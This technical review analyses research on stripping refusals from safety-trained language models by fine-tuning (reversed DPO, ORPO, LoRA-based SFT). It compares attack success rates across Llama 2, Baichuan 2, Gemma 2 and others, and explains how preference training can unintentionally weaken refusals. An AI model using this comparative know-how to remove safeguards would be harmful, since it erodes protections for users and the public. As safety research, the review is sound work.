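Reversed DPO changed Llama 2 13B but did not make it more compliant. Its attack success rate on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,938 requests, fell from 28.84% to 8.72%. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, fell from 6.97 to 1.77, which is lower than the 2.38 scored by the smaller Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no chat training.

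The same method removed most refusals from Baichuan 2. The table gives attack success rates on three request sets and scores on four ability tests: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for reasoning, HumanEval for programming, and MT-Bench.

| Model and training | ForbidQ | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 7B, before | 36.41% | 3.65% | 27.14% | 52.98 | 36.19 | 14.63 | 5.76 |
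| 7B, SFT | 85.13% | 71.73% | 68.58% | 52.19 | 35.08 | 16.46 | 5.51 |
| 7B, reversed DPO | 87.95% | 80.38% | 74.77% | 49.93 | 34.79 | 18.90 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan 2 13B, before | 34.87% | 4.04% | 28.90% | 56.87 | 40.97 | 23.78 | 6.68 |
| 13B, SFT | 87.69% | 75.77% | 72.14% | 52.34 | 35.92 | 19.51 | 3.60 |
| 13B, reversed DPO | 71.03% | 58.85% | 65.53% | 52.39 | 35.81 | 4.88 | 2.96 |

For the 7B model, reversed DPO gave higher attack success than SFT on all three sets but lowered knowledge and conversation scores somewhat more. For the 13B model, it gave lower attack success than SFT and damaged programming ability much more. The model solved 39 of HumanEval's 164 problems before training, 32 after SFT and 8 after reversed DPO. The paired responses explain less of the drop in conversation scores, because every kind of fine-tuning that Yi and colleagues tried on this model, including SFT on ordinary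 harmless instructions, lowered its MT-Bench score to 4.19 or less.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced refusals. SFT on LIMA, a small set of general instructions and answers, raised Baichuan 2 7B's attack success rate on AdvBench from 3.65% to 32.31%, and SFT on WizardLM, a larger instruction set, raised it to 15.77%. Reversed DPO raised it to 80.38%, so harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to explain most of that rise. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless runs used SFT, and applying DPO to harmless pairs would be a closer control.

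Yi and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 is the more robust family, noting that handwritten jailbreaks also worked on Baichuan 2 and failed on Llama 2. But SFT on the TDC answers took Llama 2 7B to 97.88% on AdvBench and Baichuan 2 7B only to 71.73%. If Llama 2 were simply harder to change, SFT should also have had less effect on it, so the difference must come from something about DPO on this model.

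### What the attack success rates count

One of the four test sets, 50 requests from TDC, overlaps with the training requests, which also came from TDC. On this set, reversed DPO took Baichuan 2 7B from 4% to 76%. Yi and colleagues mark the overlap, and the table above leaves these figures out.

Requests in the other sets can still resemble the training requests. To check this, Yi and colleagues measured the similarity of each of the 2,898 test requests to its nearest training request, then split them into 636 close requests and 2,262 distant ones. If the models had only learned to answer familiar requests, attack success should be much higher on the close ones. After reversed DPO, success on the close requests ranged from 28 points lower to 7 points higher than on the distant ones, depending on the model. Yi and colleagues call these differences marginal, which understates the 28-point gap,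 but that gap is in the opposite direction from what overlap would produce. The close group may contain more of the blatantly harmful requests that models refuse most firmly.

A single judge, an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, labelled all the answers. The 92% agreement with people that Yi and colleagues report is for GPT-4, which they used separately to compare how harmful two answers were. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge of refusal, its kappa with human labels was only 0.53, and it recognised 54.1% of the compliant answers. Those error rates can't apply here, because a judge that catches 54.1% of harmful answers would report about 54% even if every answer were harmful, and this one reported 97.88%. Xie and colleagues' test used different instructions and answers, and the judge's accuracy on Yi and colleagues' data is unknown.

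The judge's instructions also make some of the baselines misleading. For a harmful request, the judge was to say yes only if the answer contained detailed harmful content, and no if it merely promised help or went off topic. For a harmless request, it was to say yes to any usable answer. The test sets include harmless requests, especially ForbidQ, which covers health, legal and financial advice as well as crime. Before the fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 43.59% on ForbidQ (170 of 390 answers), but many of those 170 answers may have been ordinary advice. Yi and colleagues looked at samples from the categories with the highest rates and found them less harmful than the rest.

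Llama 2 13B's original score of 28.84% on HarmfulQA may likewise have come partly from usable answers to mild questions, which the damaged model could no longer write. AdvBench is easier to interpret because all four models started near zero on it.

### Was Llama 2 tied more tightly to its reference?

Yi and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from $\beta$, which controls how closely DPO keeps a model to its reference model. They tried three values for each model and selected the largest for both Llama 2 models, the middle one for Baichuan 2 13B and the smallest for Baichuan 2 7B. They think a larger $\beta$ suits Llama 2, which therefore stays closer to its reference model and keeps refusing.

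The order fits, but Llama 2 13B is a counterexample. It had the same $\beta$ as Llama 2 7B and still lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, so the stronger tie to the original model did not keep it close. Yi and colleagues also chose $\beta$ after seeing how the runs turned out, so the explanation still has to account for why a weaker tie didn't suit Llama 2.

Nor does a larger $\beta$ always keep a model closer to its reference. In the gradient above, $\beta$ also multiplies the size of each update, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls below some small tolerance $\tau$. Solving for the gap at that point gives

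$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

When $\beta$ is $2\tau$ or less, the updates are negligible from the start, so the model hardly changes. The gap is widest at about $\beta=4.6\tau$ and narrows beyond that. Raising $\beta$ from $10\tau$ to $100\tau$ cuts the gap to about a fifth of its size.

Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary preferences. Kruzhilov measured the KL divergence, which grows as a model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. The divergence ended at 0.83 per token with a moderate $\beta$ and 0.54 with a $\beta$ five times larger, and it barely changed with a very small $\beta$. Those runs used plain gradient descent. Optimisers that rescale each step are more common, and they partly hide the effect. Testing Yi and colleagues' explanation would require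 measuring how far each model moved, which can't be inferred from $\beta$ alone.

### Poor tuning

The two Llama 2 runs used the same $\beta$ but different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. Llama 2 7B ended up with the smallest learning rate in the search, and the other three models with the middle one. The 7B model refused as before, while the larger steps ruined the larger Llama 2 model. This is what one would expect if a usable setting lay somewhere in between, although the models also differ in size.

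The search gives some evidence that a poor choice of hyperparameters does not explain the failure on Llama 2. It covered nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, and in the published plots none of them works on this model. For the 7B version, overall attack success stays below 35%, compared with 26% before training (calculated from the four test sets). For the 13B version it stays below 15%. Yi and colleagues therefore did not overlook a good setting among those they tried. But neighbouring learning rates were a factor of ten apart, so the search could easily have missed a narrow working range. For SFT they tried at least five learning rates, spaced much more closely.

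Later experiments suggest that the range of $\beta$ in which DPO works well can be narrow. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on ordinary preferences with seven values of $\beta$. The model's average score on 11 ability tests peaked at an intermediate value and dropped sharply below it, and at the smallest value the model lost almost all of its ability. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports that a smaller $\beta$ than usual can work better but is more likely to degrade the model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) recommends running at least three seeds near sensitive values of $\beta$, because single runs there are unreliable. Yi and colleagues' tables give one figure for each model and method, with no measure of spread.

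A failed run doesn't always show up in the training statistics, which makes poor tuning harder to diagnose. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. DPO on pairs that the model had written itself reached near-perfect training metrics, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful requests held back for testing. DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap can widen while the model still writes much the same text when it generates freely. The same may have happened to Llama 2 7B, which was trained to comply rather than refuse.

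### Collapse

"Collapse" describes the outcome for Llama 2 13B well. In one published example, the model answered a harmful request by writing the same short sentence twice. Baichuan 2 13B answered another harmful request with the single word "pure". Yi and colleagues write that reversed DPO often left the more firmly trained models unchanged or made them produce invalid responses. One combination in the search gave Llama 2 13B infinite or undefined probabilities.

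*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a mechanism for repetitive output after DPO. When training pushes down a response that is already improbable, most of the probability it loses goes to the outputs that were already most probable, and the model can end up repeating common words and phrases. The effect should be weaker when the model wrote the rejected responses itself, as in Yi and colleagues' work, because these start out probable. The mechanism therefore doesn't predict collapse at the start of their training, but it could apply later, once training has made the refusals improbable and continues to push them down.

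Llama 2 7B still refuses after fine-tuning. Its published example is a fluent refusal, nearly the same as the original model's, so collapse doesn't explain its low attack success rate. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish it from the other Llama 2 model, which also has a low rate but can barely answer.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports a split like the one seen in 2023, with one method badly damaging one model and barely affecting another. ORPO cut Llama 3.2 3B's average score over eight kinds of task from 6.33 to 2.12, but SmolLM 3B's only from 4.84 to 4.70. DPO left both models close to where they had started.

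### Differences between the two families

Yi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They measured each model's perplexity, the inverse of its typical per-token probability, on the compliant TDC answers. Baichuan 2 7B had a much lower perplexity than the other three models, meaning that it already gave these answers a higher probability. This may be why it changed so readily. It can't be why Baichuan 2 13B changed, because that model's perplexity was not similarly low, yet reversed DPO still raised its attack success on AdvBench to 58.85%.

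Yi and colleagues also computed how strongly each layer's weights respond to the compliant answers. The early processing layers responded most in Llama 2, while the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, responded most in Baichuan 2. They speculate that safety training is harder to undo when it alters the processing layers. But they compared only two model families, so any other difference between the two would fit the result equally well.

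The same problem affects explanations based on how the developers trained the models. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes SFT on safe answers, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety, and a step that trains the model to answer as if it had been told to be safe. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes safety reinforcement that began with DPO on a limited amount of data, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing these four models cannot establish whether reversed DPO undoes refusals more easily where DPO helped to create them, because the models also differ in their pretraining data and much else. A fair test would give each kind of safety training to a separate copy of one base model, then apply the same reversed pairs to both.

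### What the refusals contributed

Replacing SFT with reversed DPO raised attack success on AdvBench by 8.7 points for Baichuan 2 7B, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Baichuan 2 13B and by 97.1 points for Llama 2 7B. The Baichuan 2 7B result shows that reversed pairs can remove most refusals from a chat model while leaving it functional, but it is weak evidence that the refusals in the pairs helped. The 8.7-point increase is 45 answers out of 520, and in Young's experiments with weight edits, changing only the seed often changed the refusal rate by that much.

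The contribution of rejected responses may also depend on the stage of training and the prompts tested. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits DPO's updates into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. At several points in training, Wang and colleagues checked whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end. On prompts like those in training, nearly all of this movement came from the part that raises preferred responses. On prompts from a different collection, the part that lowers rejected responses at first moved the model away from its final answers, and only later towards them. The study used ordinary helpfulness data, not refusals, but if refusals behave similarly, a short training run could miss what the pairs add on unfamiliar requests.

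Llama 2 7B's result also doesn't show that paired training in general is weak. SFT on the same compliant answers worked almost completely, and ORPO, another paired method, includes an SFT term that DPO lacks. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found ORPO more effective than DPO at removing refusals on newer models, and resistance again varied from model to model.

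## Six fine-tuning methods compared on the same requests and answers

Yi and colleagues compared SFT with one paired method on models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained four later models with six methods, including SFT, DPO and ORPO. On three of the models, SFT worked about as well as ORPO. On the fourth, Google's Gemma 2, only ORPO led the model to answer most harmful requests.

### One dataset, six ways of training

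The training data consist of 390 triplets, 30 in each of 13 categories. Each triplet contains a harmful request, a compliant answer and a refusal. Zhang and colleagues obtained the compliant answers from ChatGPT and checked them by hand.

Four of the methods are versions of SFT, which ignores the refusal, and they differ in which parameters they train. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model. QLoRA does the same on a compressed copy of the model, which saves memory. AdaLoRA uses larger matrices in the parts of the model where they help most and smaller ones elsewhere. IA3 instead learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals, so it trains far fewer parameters.

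DPO and ORPO use the whole triplet, with the compliant answer as the preferred response and the refusal as the rejected one. Both train added matrices of the same size as LoRA's, but each of the three methods uses a different loss. The SFT runs also used different software and a higher learning rate than the DPO and ORPO runs, so a gap between LoRA and ORPO may come partly from the size of the training steps. DPO and ORPO used the same software and learning rate, so a gap between them is easier to attribute to the loss.

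The models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 1,900 requests from four public sets, after removing any that closely resembled the training requests. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini judged each answer. The share they jointly marked as unsafe is an attack success rate, which the paper calls an unsafety score.

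It isn't clear how many of the three judges had to flag an answer for it to count. The main text describes a majority vote, but an appendix requires "more than two", which would mean all three and would give lower rates. The combined verdict matched human labels on 84% of 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the 32 mismatches were mostly false alarms or misses, so nobody can use them to correct the rates.

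### Attack success by method and model

The last column of the table comes from an additional test in which Zhang and colleagues applied SFT to all of a model's weights, without added matrices.

| Model | Before | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO | SFT, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.11% | 73.58% | 68.21% | 75.95% | 52.00% | 41.47% | 75.79% | 73.74% |
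| Mistral 7B | 53.11% | 78.11% | 75.53% | 72.58% | 56.00% | 59.63% | 77.42% | 79.16% |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.84% | 75.37% | 63.89% | 49.32% | 33.84% | 42.68% | 68.95% | 80.11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.16% | 8.89% | 10.95% | 2.37% | 2.11% | 22.58% | 79.58% | 51.32% |
| Average | 28.81% | 58.99% | 54.65% | 50.06% | 35.99% | 41.59% | 75.44% | 71.08% |

ORPO has the highest average, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most effective method, but its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, AdaLoRA produced three more harmful answers than ORPO out of 1,900, and on Mistral and GLM-4, LoRA scored higher. Without Gemma 2, the average is 75.7% for LoRA and 74.1% for ORPO. The table gives one figure per model and method, with no repeated runs. The gaps between LoRA and ORPO on the other three models are smaller than the median difference between seeds in Young's weight edits.

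A ceiling on scores may also hide differences between the stronger methods. No model scored much above 80%, whatever its starting point. The weakened models also showed a similar pattern across the categories of harm, giving harmful answers often on malware and fraud but less often on legal and medical questions. A full answer to a legal or medical question is often ordinary advice, which a judge would rate as safe. Legal, medical and financial questions make up 255 of the 1,900 test requests, so even a model that never refused might score well below 100%.

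Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the profiles to the training data. They measured how similar the responses within each training category are, and suggest that models pick up repetitive categories more easily. Malware responses are the most uniform, and legal opinion responses are among the least. But illegal activity, one of the most affected categories, ranks only tenth of 13 for uniformity. A second training set provides better evidence that the data influences the profiles. Both sets cover financial questions, but the main set made the models' answers to them less safe, while the second hardly changed them.

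### How effective was DPO?

The paper describes DPO's results inconsistently. The main results place it in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and an appendix gives that tier's average attack success as 48 to 59%. In the experiment on training data size, Zhang and colleagues call DPO largely ineffective at every size. DPO averages 41.59% in their exact figures, which is below the stated range and closer to IA3's average than to AdaLoRA's.

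The average also combines quite different results. DPO raised attack success by about 6 points on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 18 on GLM-4 and 20 on Gemma 2. "Largely ineffective" fairly describes the first two results, and even IA3 had a larger effect on Llama 3.1. On Gemma 2, DPO raised attack success more than all four SFT methods that trained only a small addition to the model, but the model still gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of the requests.

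Meta used DPO in Llama 3.1's safety training, and reversed DPO changed this model least. This is evidence against the idea that reversed pairs work best on refusals that DPO helped create, but it is only one case.

### Gemma 2

Before training, Gemma 2 gave harmful answers to 2.16% of the requests. After SFT with small additions, the rate was at most 10.95%. ORPO raised it to 79.58%, higher than any of the six methods produced on any other model. Gemma 2's resistance to fine-tuning therefore depended on the kind of training.

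SFT on all the weights brought Gemma 2 to 51.32%, so imitation alone can also remove much of its safety behaviour if it changes enough weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss matters more than the number of trained weights, because ORPO removed more of the safety behaviour while training less than 1% as many. This holds for Gemma 2, but on Mistral and GLM-4, SFT on all the weights removed more than ORPO did.

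Gemma 2 is also the only model on which both parts of ORPO, imitation and comparison, seem necessary. LoRA, which only trains the model to imitate compliant responses, raised attack success by 7 points. DPO, which only trains it by comparing compliant responses with refusals, raised it by 20. ORPO raised it by 77, far more than the two combined. On the other three models, imitation alone raised attack success as much as ORPO did, so adding refusals to the training data made no measurable difference.

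Zhang and colleagues checked these results by repeating the experiment with the 100 examples from *Shadow Alignment*, adding a refusal to each for the paired methods. ORPO again had the highest average attack success, 61%, followed by LoRA with 48% and QLoRA with 47%. Gemma 2 again accounts for the gap, because ORPO raised attack success on that model from 2% to 54% and no other method had much effect. If LoRA left Gemma 2 close to 2%, LoRA and ORPO both averaged about 63% on the other three models.

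The reason Gemma 2 resisted the small SFT additions is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in safety data are the cause, but the developers have not published their data.

### Why ORPO might do more than DPO

The loss functions suggest two possible reasons for the gap between ORPO and DPO, but no experiment in the paper tests them by changing one part of a loss at a time.

One possible explanation for the difference between ORPO and DPO is ORPO's imitation term. DPO has no such term, so it can lower its loss by making the refusal less likely without making any useful answer likely. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation. The SFT results on Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4 support it, because training those models to imitate the same answers worked well without comparing the answers with refusals.

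The other is the frozen reference, which makes DPO's loss depend on how far the model has moved and not on which response it currently favours. This can matter a great deal when a long answer competes with a short refusal. In an invented example, the refusal has 20 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, and the compliant answer has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.4. Some training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5. DPO adds up the changes over all the tokens, so the gap between the two gains is

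$$\Delta = 300\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} - 20\log\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 66.9 + 2.4 = 69.3$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in DPO, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. Training on this pair has almost stopped, although a typical refusal token is still much more probable than a typical token of the answer. In ORPO, the weight of the odds term follows from the gradient that Hong and colleagues derive:

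$$\left[1+\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_C\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_R\mid x)}\right]^{-1}$$

In the example, it falls only from 0.93 to 0.80, because the refusal still has higher odds than the answer. The imitation term also keeps raising the probability of the answer.

Research on ordinary preferences supports this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined which of two responses a model assigns a higher probability. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, a DPO loss of 0.6 or less guarantees that the trained model does too. If the reference model has the order wrong, even slightly, the loss can become very small before the order changes, and in the paper's experiments DPO rarely reversed it. A model that refuses firmly will start with nearly every reversed safety pair in the wrong order.

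However, the ranking is an imperfect guide to what a model will write. A page-long answer usually has a lower total probability than a one-sentence refusal because it has more tokens. A model might therefore begin to comply while still assigning a particular refusal a higher probability than a particular long answer. Chen and colleagues mention this effect and also report rankings corrected for length, but they did not study refusals.

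DPO may also have started from an unsuitable model. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to follow an SFT stage, so that the reference model already gives the preferred responses a reasonable probability. Here, the reference model was the original chat model, which had learned to avoid such responses. Even an SFT stage does not guarantee success. When Hong and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model on ordinary preferences, SFT followed by DPO produced output they could not evaluate, while their own method, ORPO, produced a capable assistant.

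Poor tuning is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues used largely default settings and report no search over $\beta$, and Yi and colleagues' results may have been sensitive to $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues' settings were strong enough to change a model, because DPO was the most effective method in their paper for making weakened models refuse again. A direct test would add an imitation term to DPO, remove the one in ORPO, and tune each version separately.

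### How many examples each method needed

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 1 to 30 triplets per category. LoRA needed the fewest. With one triplet per category, 13 in total, it sharply raised attack success on every model except Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at about five per category. AdaLoRA and ORPO took effect more gradually, though ORPO eventually reached higher rates. DPO and IA3 had little effect with any amount of data.

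LoRA's advantage may have more to do with step size than with data. Every run made the same number of passes over its examples, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps. LoRA took larger steps than ORPO, so it could change the model more in a short run. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train with ORPO for longer on the same 13 examples.

### The cost in general ability

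Zhang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The average score over the four models was 74.66 before fine-tuning. It fell to 68.50 after LoRA, 69.87 after QLoRA and 73.61 after ORPO, and rose to 75.69 after DPO. AdaLoRA and IA3 changed it by less than a point.

Part of the drop in scores after LoRA comes from answers in the wrong format. Llama 3.1's BoolQ score fell from 85.20 to 66.12, and 21.62% of its answers did not follow the required format. If the test counted all of these as wrong, the model got 84.4% of the rest right, almost the same as before. It had apparently become worse at following format instructions, while its reading comprehension had hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the other models did not have this problem, but they do not separately explain why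 GLM-4's average fell by 8.7 points after LoRA, as much as Llama 3.1's.

DPO's small gain is probably noise. Nearly all of it comes from GSM8K, where every reported score is a multiple of 1/64, so each model probably answered only 64 questions. If so, the gain is ten more correct answers out of 256 across the four models, eight of them from Mistral. A difference this small is little evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that weakening refusals may restore abilities that safety training had suppressed. DPO may have preserved ability mainly because it changed the models so little.

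### A comparison without preference pairs

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (NDSS 2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues compared SFT on harmful answers with three other ways of weakening refusals. One changes the system prompt. Another edits selected weights directly. The third, their own, trains a model to represent harmful requests internally the same way it represents harmless ones, and needs no harmful answers. None of the methods uses preference pairs.

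In their main experiments, Gong and colleagues ran each method three times on Llama 2-Chat 7B, Beaver 7B and an earlier version of Mistral 7B. They measured attack success on 50 requests from StrongREJECT, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. SFT with LoRA on 100 examples raised the rate from 2% to 88% on Llama 2, from 40% to 86% on Beaver and from 64% to 92% on Mistral. Changing the instructions had no effect on Llama 2, and editing weights worked on Llama 2 but not on the other two. The team's own method reached up to 83.3% on Llama 2, close to the 88% from SFT.

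SFT also had the largest effect on three further models:

| Model | Before | Changed instructions | Edited weights | Internal-state training | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.0% | 17.3% | 54.7% | 68.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 30.0% | 25.3% | 74.0% | 69.3% | 80.0% |

With 50 requests, each answer counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The classifier may also sometimes have been too lenient. On the original Mistral, it marked 64% of the answers as harmful, while people marked 76%. Neither problem is large enough to explain the rise in harmful answers from the Llama models, which started close to zero.

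These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings for most models, where SFT alone was enough. However, these results cannot show whether a paired method would have done better.

Gong and colleagues' results raise doubts about the ranking of the weaker methods. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, IA3 had little effect on most models. Gong and colleagues chose settings separately for each method and model, and their IA3 runs raised Llama 2 7B's attack success from 2% to 72%. The two teams also used different models and data, but IA3 is evidently not weak in general. The same could be true of DPO, which Gong and colleagues did not test.

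The number of examples also predicts the effect of SFT poorly. On Llama 2 7B, ten examples from *Shadow Alignment* raised attack success by 6 points with LoRA, while ten from another collection raised it by 88.7. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 13 examples may therefore apply only to their own dataset.

The loss of ability from LoRA also varied. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the full set of 100 examples that gave the 88% result lowered its average score on three ability tests by only 0.3 points, compared with the 8.7 points that Llama 3.1 lost in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

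A low starting rate of harmful answers does not show how well a model's refusals will withstand fine-tuning, so it does not explain Gemma 2's resistance. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 both gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests, though on different tests. LoRA raised the rate to 88% for Llama 2 but only to 8.89% for Gemma 2.

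## Harmless pairs that change how a model treats harmful requests

Yi et al. and Zhang et al. set out to weaken refusals by training models on compliant answers to harmful requests. Refusals can also weaken when the training data contain no such answers, as happened in one experiment meant to make models refuse more and in another meant to stop a model from declining harmless questions.

### When both responses lose probability

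DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two gains, so very different models can have the same loss. In an invented example, the preferred response starts with a log probability of −20 and the rejected one with −5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training leaves the preferred response at −20 and lowers the rejected one to −25, the gains are 0 and −20. The margin and the loss are then

$$0.1\times[\,0-(-20)\,]=2,\qquad -\log\sigma(2)=\log(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.127$$

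If both responses become less probable and end at −30 and −35, the gains are −10 and −30. The margin is again 2.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response rises | −10 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Preferred response stays | −20 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −30 | −35 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the preferred response is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) less probable than at the start, yet the loss is as low as in the other two endings. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must gain what these two lose. Any exact wording is rarely very probable, and even the rejected response here started at only 0.7%, but the probabilities of similar wordings tend to change together. If the preferred response is a refusal and becomes this much rarer, many other refusals probably do too, and the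 model may begin to comply.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

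The first experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer the one-word response "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over several runs. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. But the reversal was temporary, and by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which means the same as the preferred response.

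This happens because a model scores each word by comparing the word's list of numbers with the model's current internal state, and training on a pair moves that state along the difference between the two words' lists. Suppose each list were a single number for how negative the word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting the number for "Never" from the number for "No" gives −1, so training lowers the score for "Never" by 2 and the score for "No" by 1. This widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the score for "Yes" by 1.

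Displacement should therefore be worst when the two responses are similar. To measure similarity in longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues grouped pairs from a general preference dataset by score and trained on each group separately. In every model tested, the preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

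### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma 2B (first generation) and Llama 3 8B, to refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to each harmful request from SORRY-Bench. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response. Both models already refused often, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

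Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. Razin and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge, which counts nonsense as refusal, so damage to the models' writing is unlikely to explain the fall. Some pairs contained a compliant answer, but refusal rates also fell when the models trained only on pairs of the same type, either two refusals or two compliant answers, so pairs of refusals were enough to weaken refusals.

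Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. They added an SFT term on the preferred response, used clearer pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer written by various other models, and kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log probability.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
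|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on clearer pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, although it left only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusal rates fell again. Having less training could explain why the filtered models' refusal rates did not fall, but not why they rose.

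The last row also shows that displacement alone doesn't determine whether refusals fall. After filtering, the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability, yet the models refused more. This is probably because, in most of the remaining pairs, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one complies. Training on these pairs makes compliance less likely, and the probability that the preferred refusal loses can go to other refusals. When the rejected response is also a refusal, training makes refusals less likely.

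A later study fits this account. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned base models from eight families on ordinary instructions, then used DPO on pairs that prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. The preferred responses again lost probability in Gemma 2, the model for which they plot it. But across the eight models, DPO lowered attack success and raised over-refusal. With unsafe answers as the rejected responses, the models became too cautious instead of too compliant.

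Their own method replaces DPO's loss with

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{g(y)}{2}$$

The constant $\tau$ adjusts the margin. The second term grows when either response's probability rises or falls from its original value. In the invented example, the first term is the same for all three endings, because the preferred response always ends 5 above the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the second term is 0.93 if the preferred response stays at −20 and 1.86 if both responses fall, so this loss is lower for the smaller change.

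Cherednichenko and Klypa report that their method has an attack success rate close to DPO's, with much less over-refusal. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose its settings using three of the tests in the final evaluation and ran the other methods with published defaults.

Discarding similar pairs also discards information, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the pairs but don't train on them directly. They make small random changes to the weights, check whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. Their results support the method for general answer quality but don't show whether it protects refusals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*,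 trace poor results from DPO safety training to a different imbalance. A model may understand one response in a pair better than the other, so they adjust how strongly each response affects training.

### Teaching a model to answer harmless requests

Developers who want less over-refusal can train a model to prefer answering a harmless request to refusing it. This training is meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, unlike the training in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but it may also reduce refusals of harmful ones.

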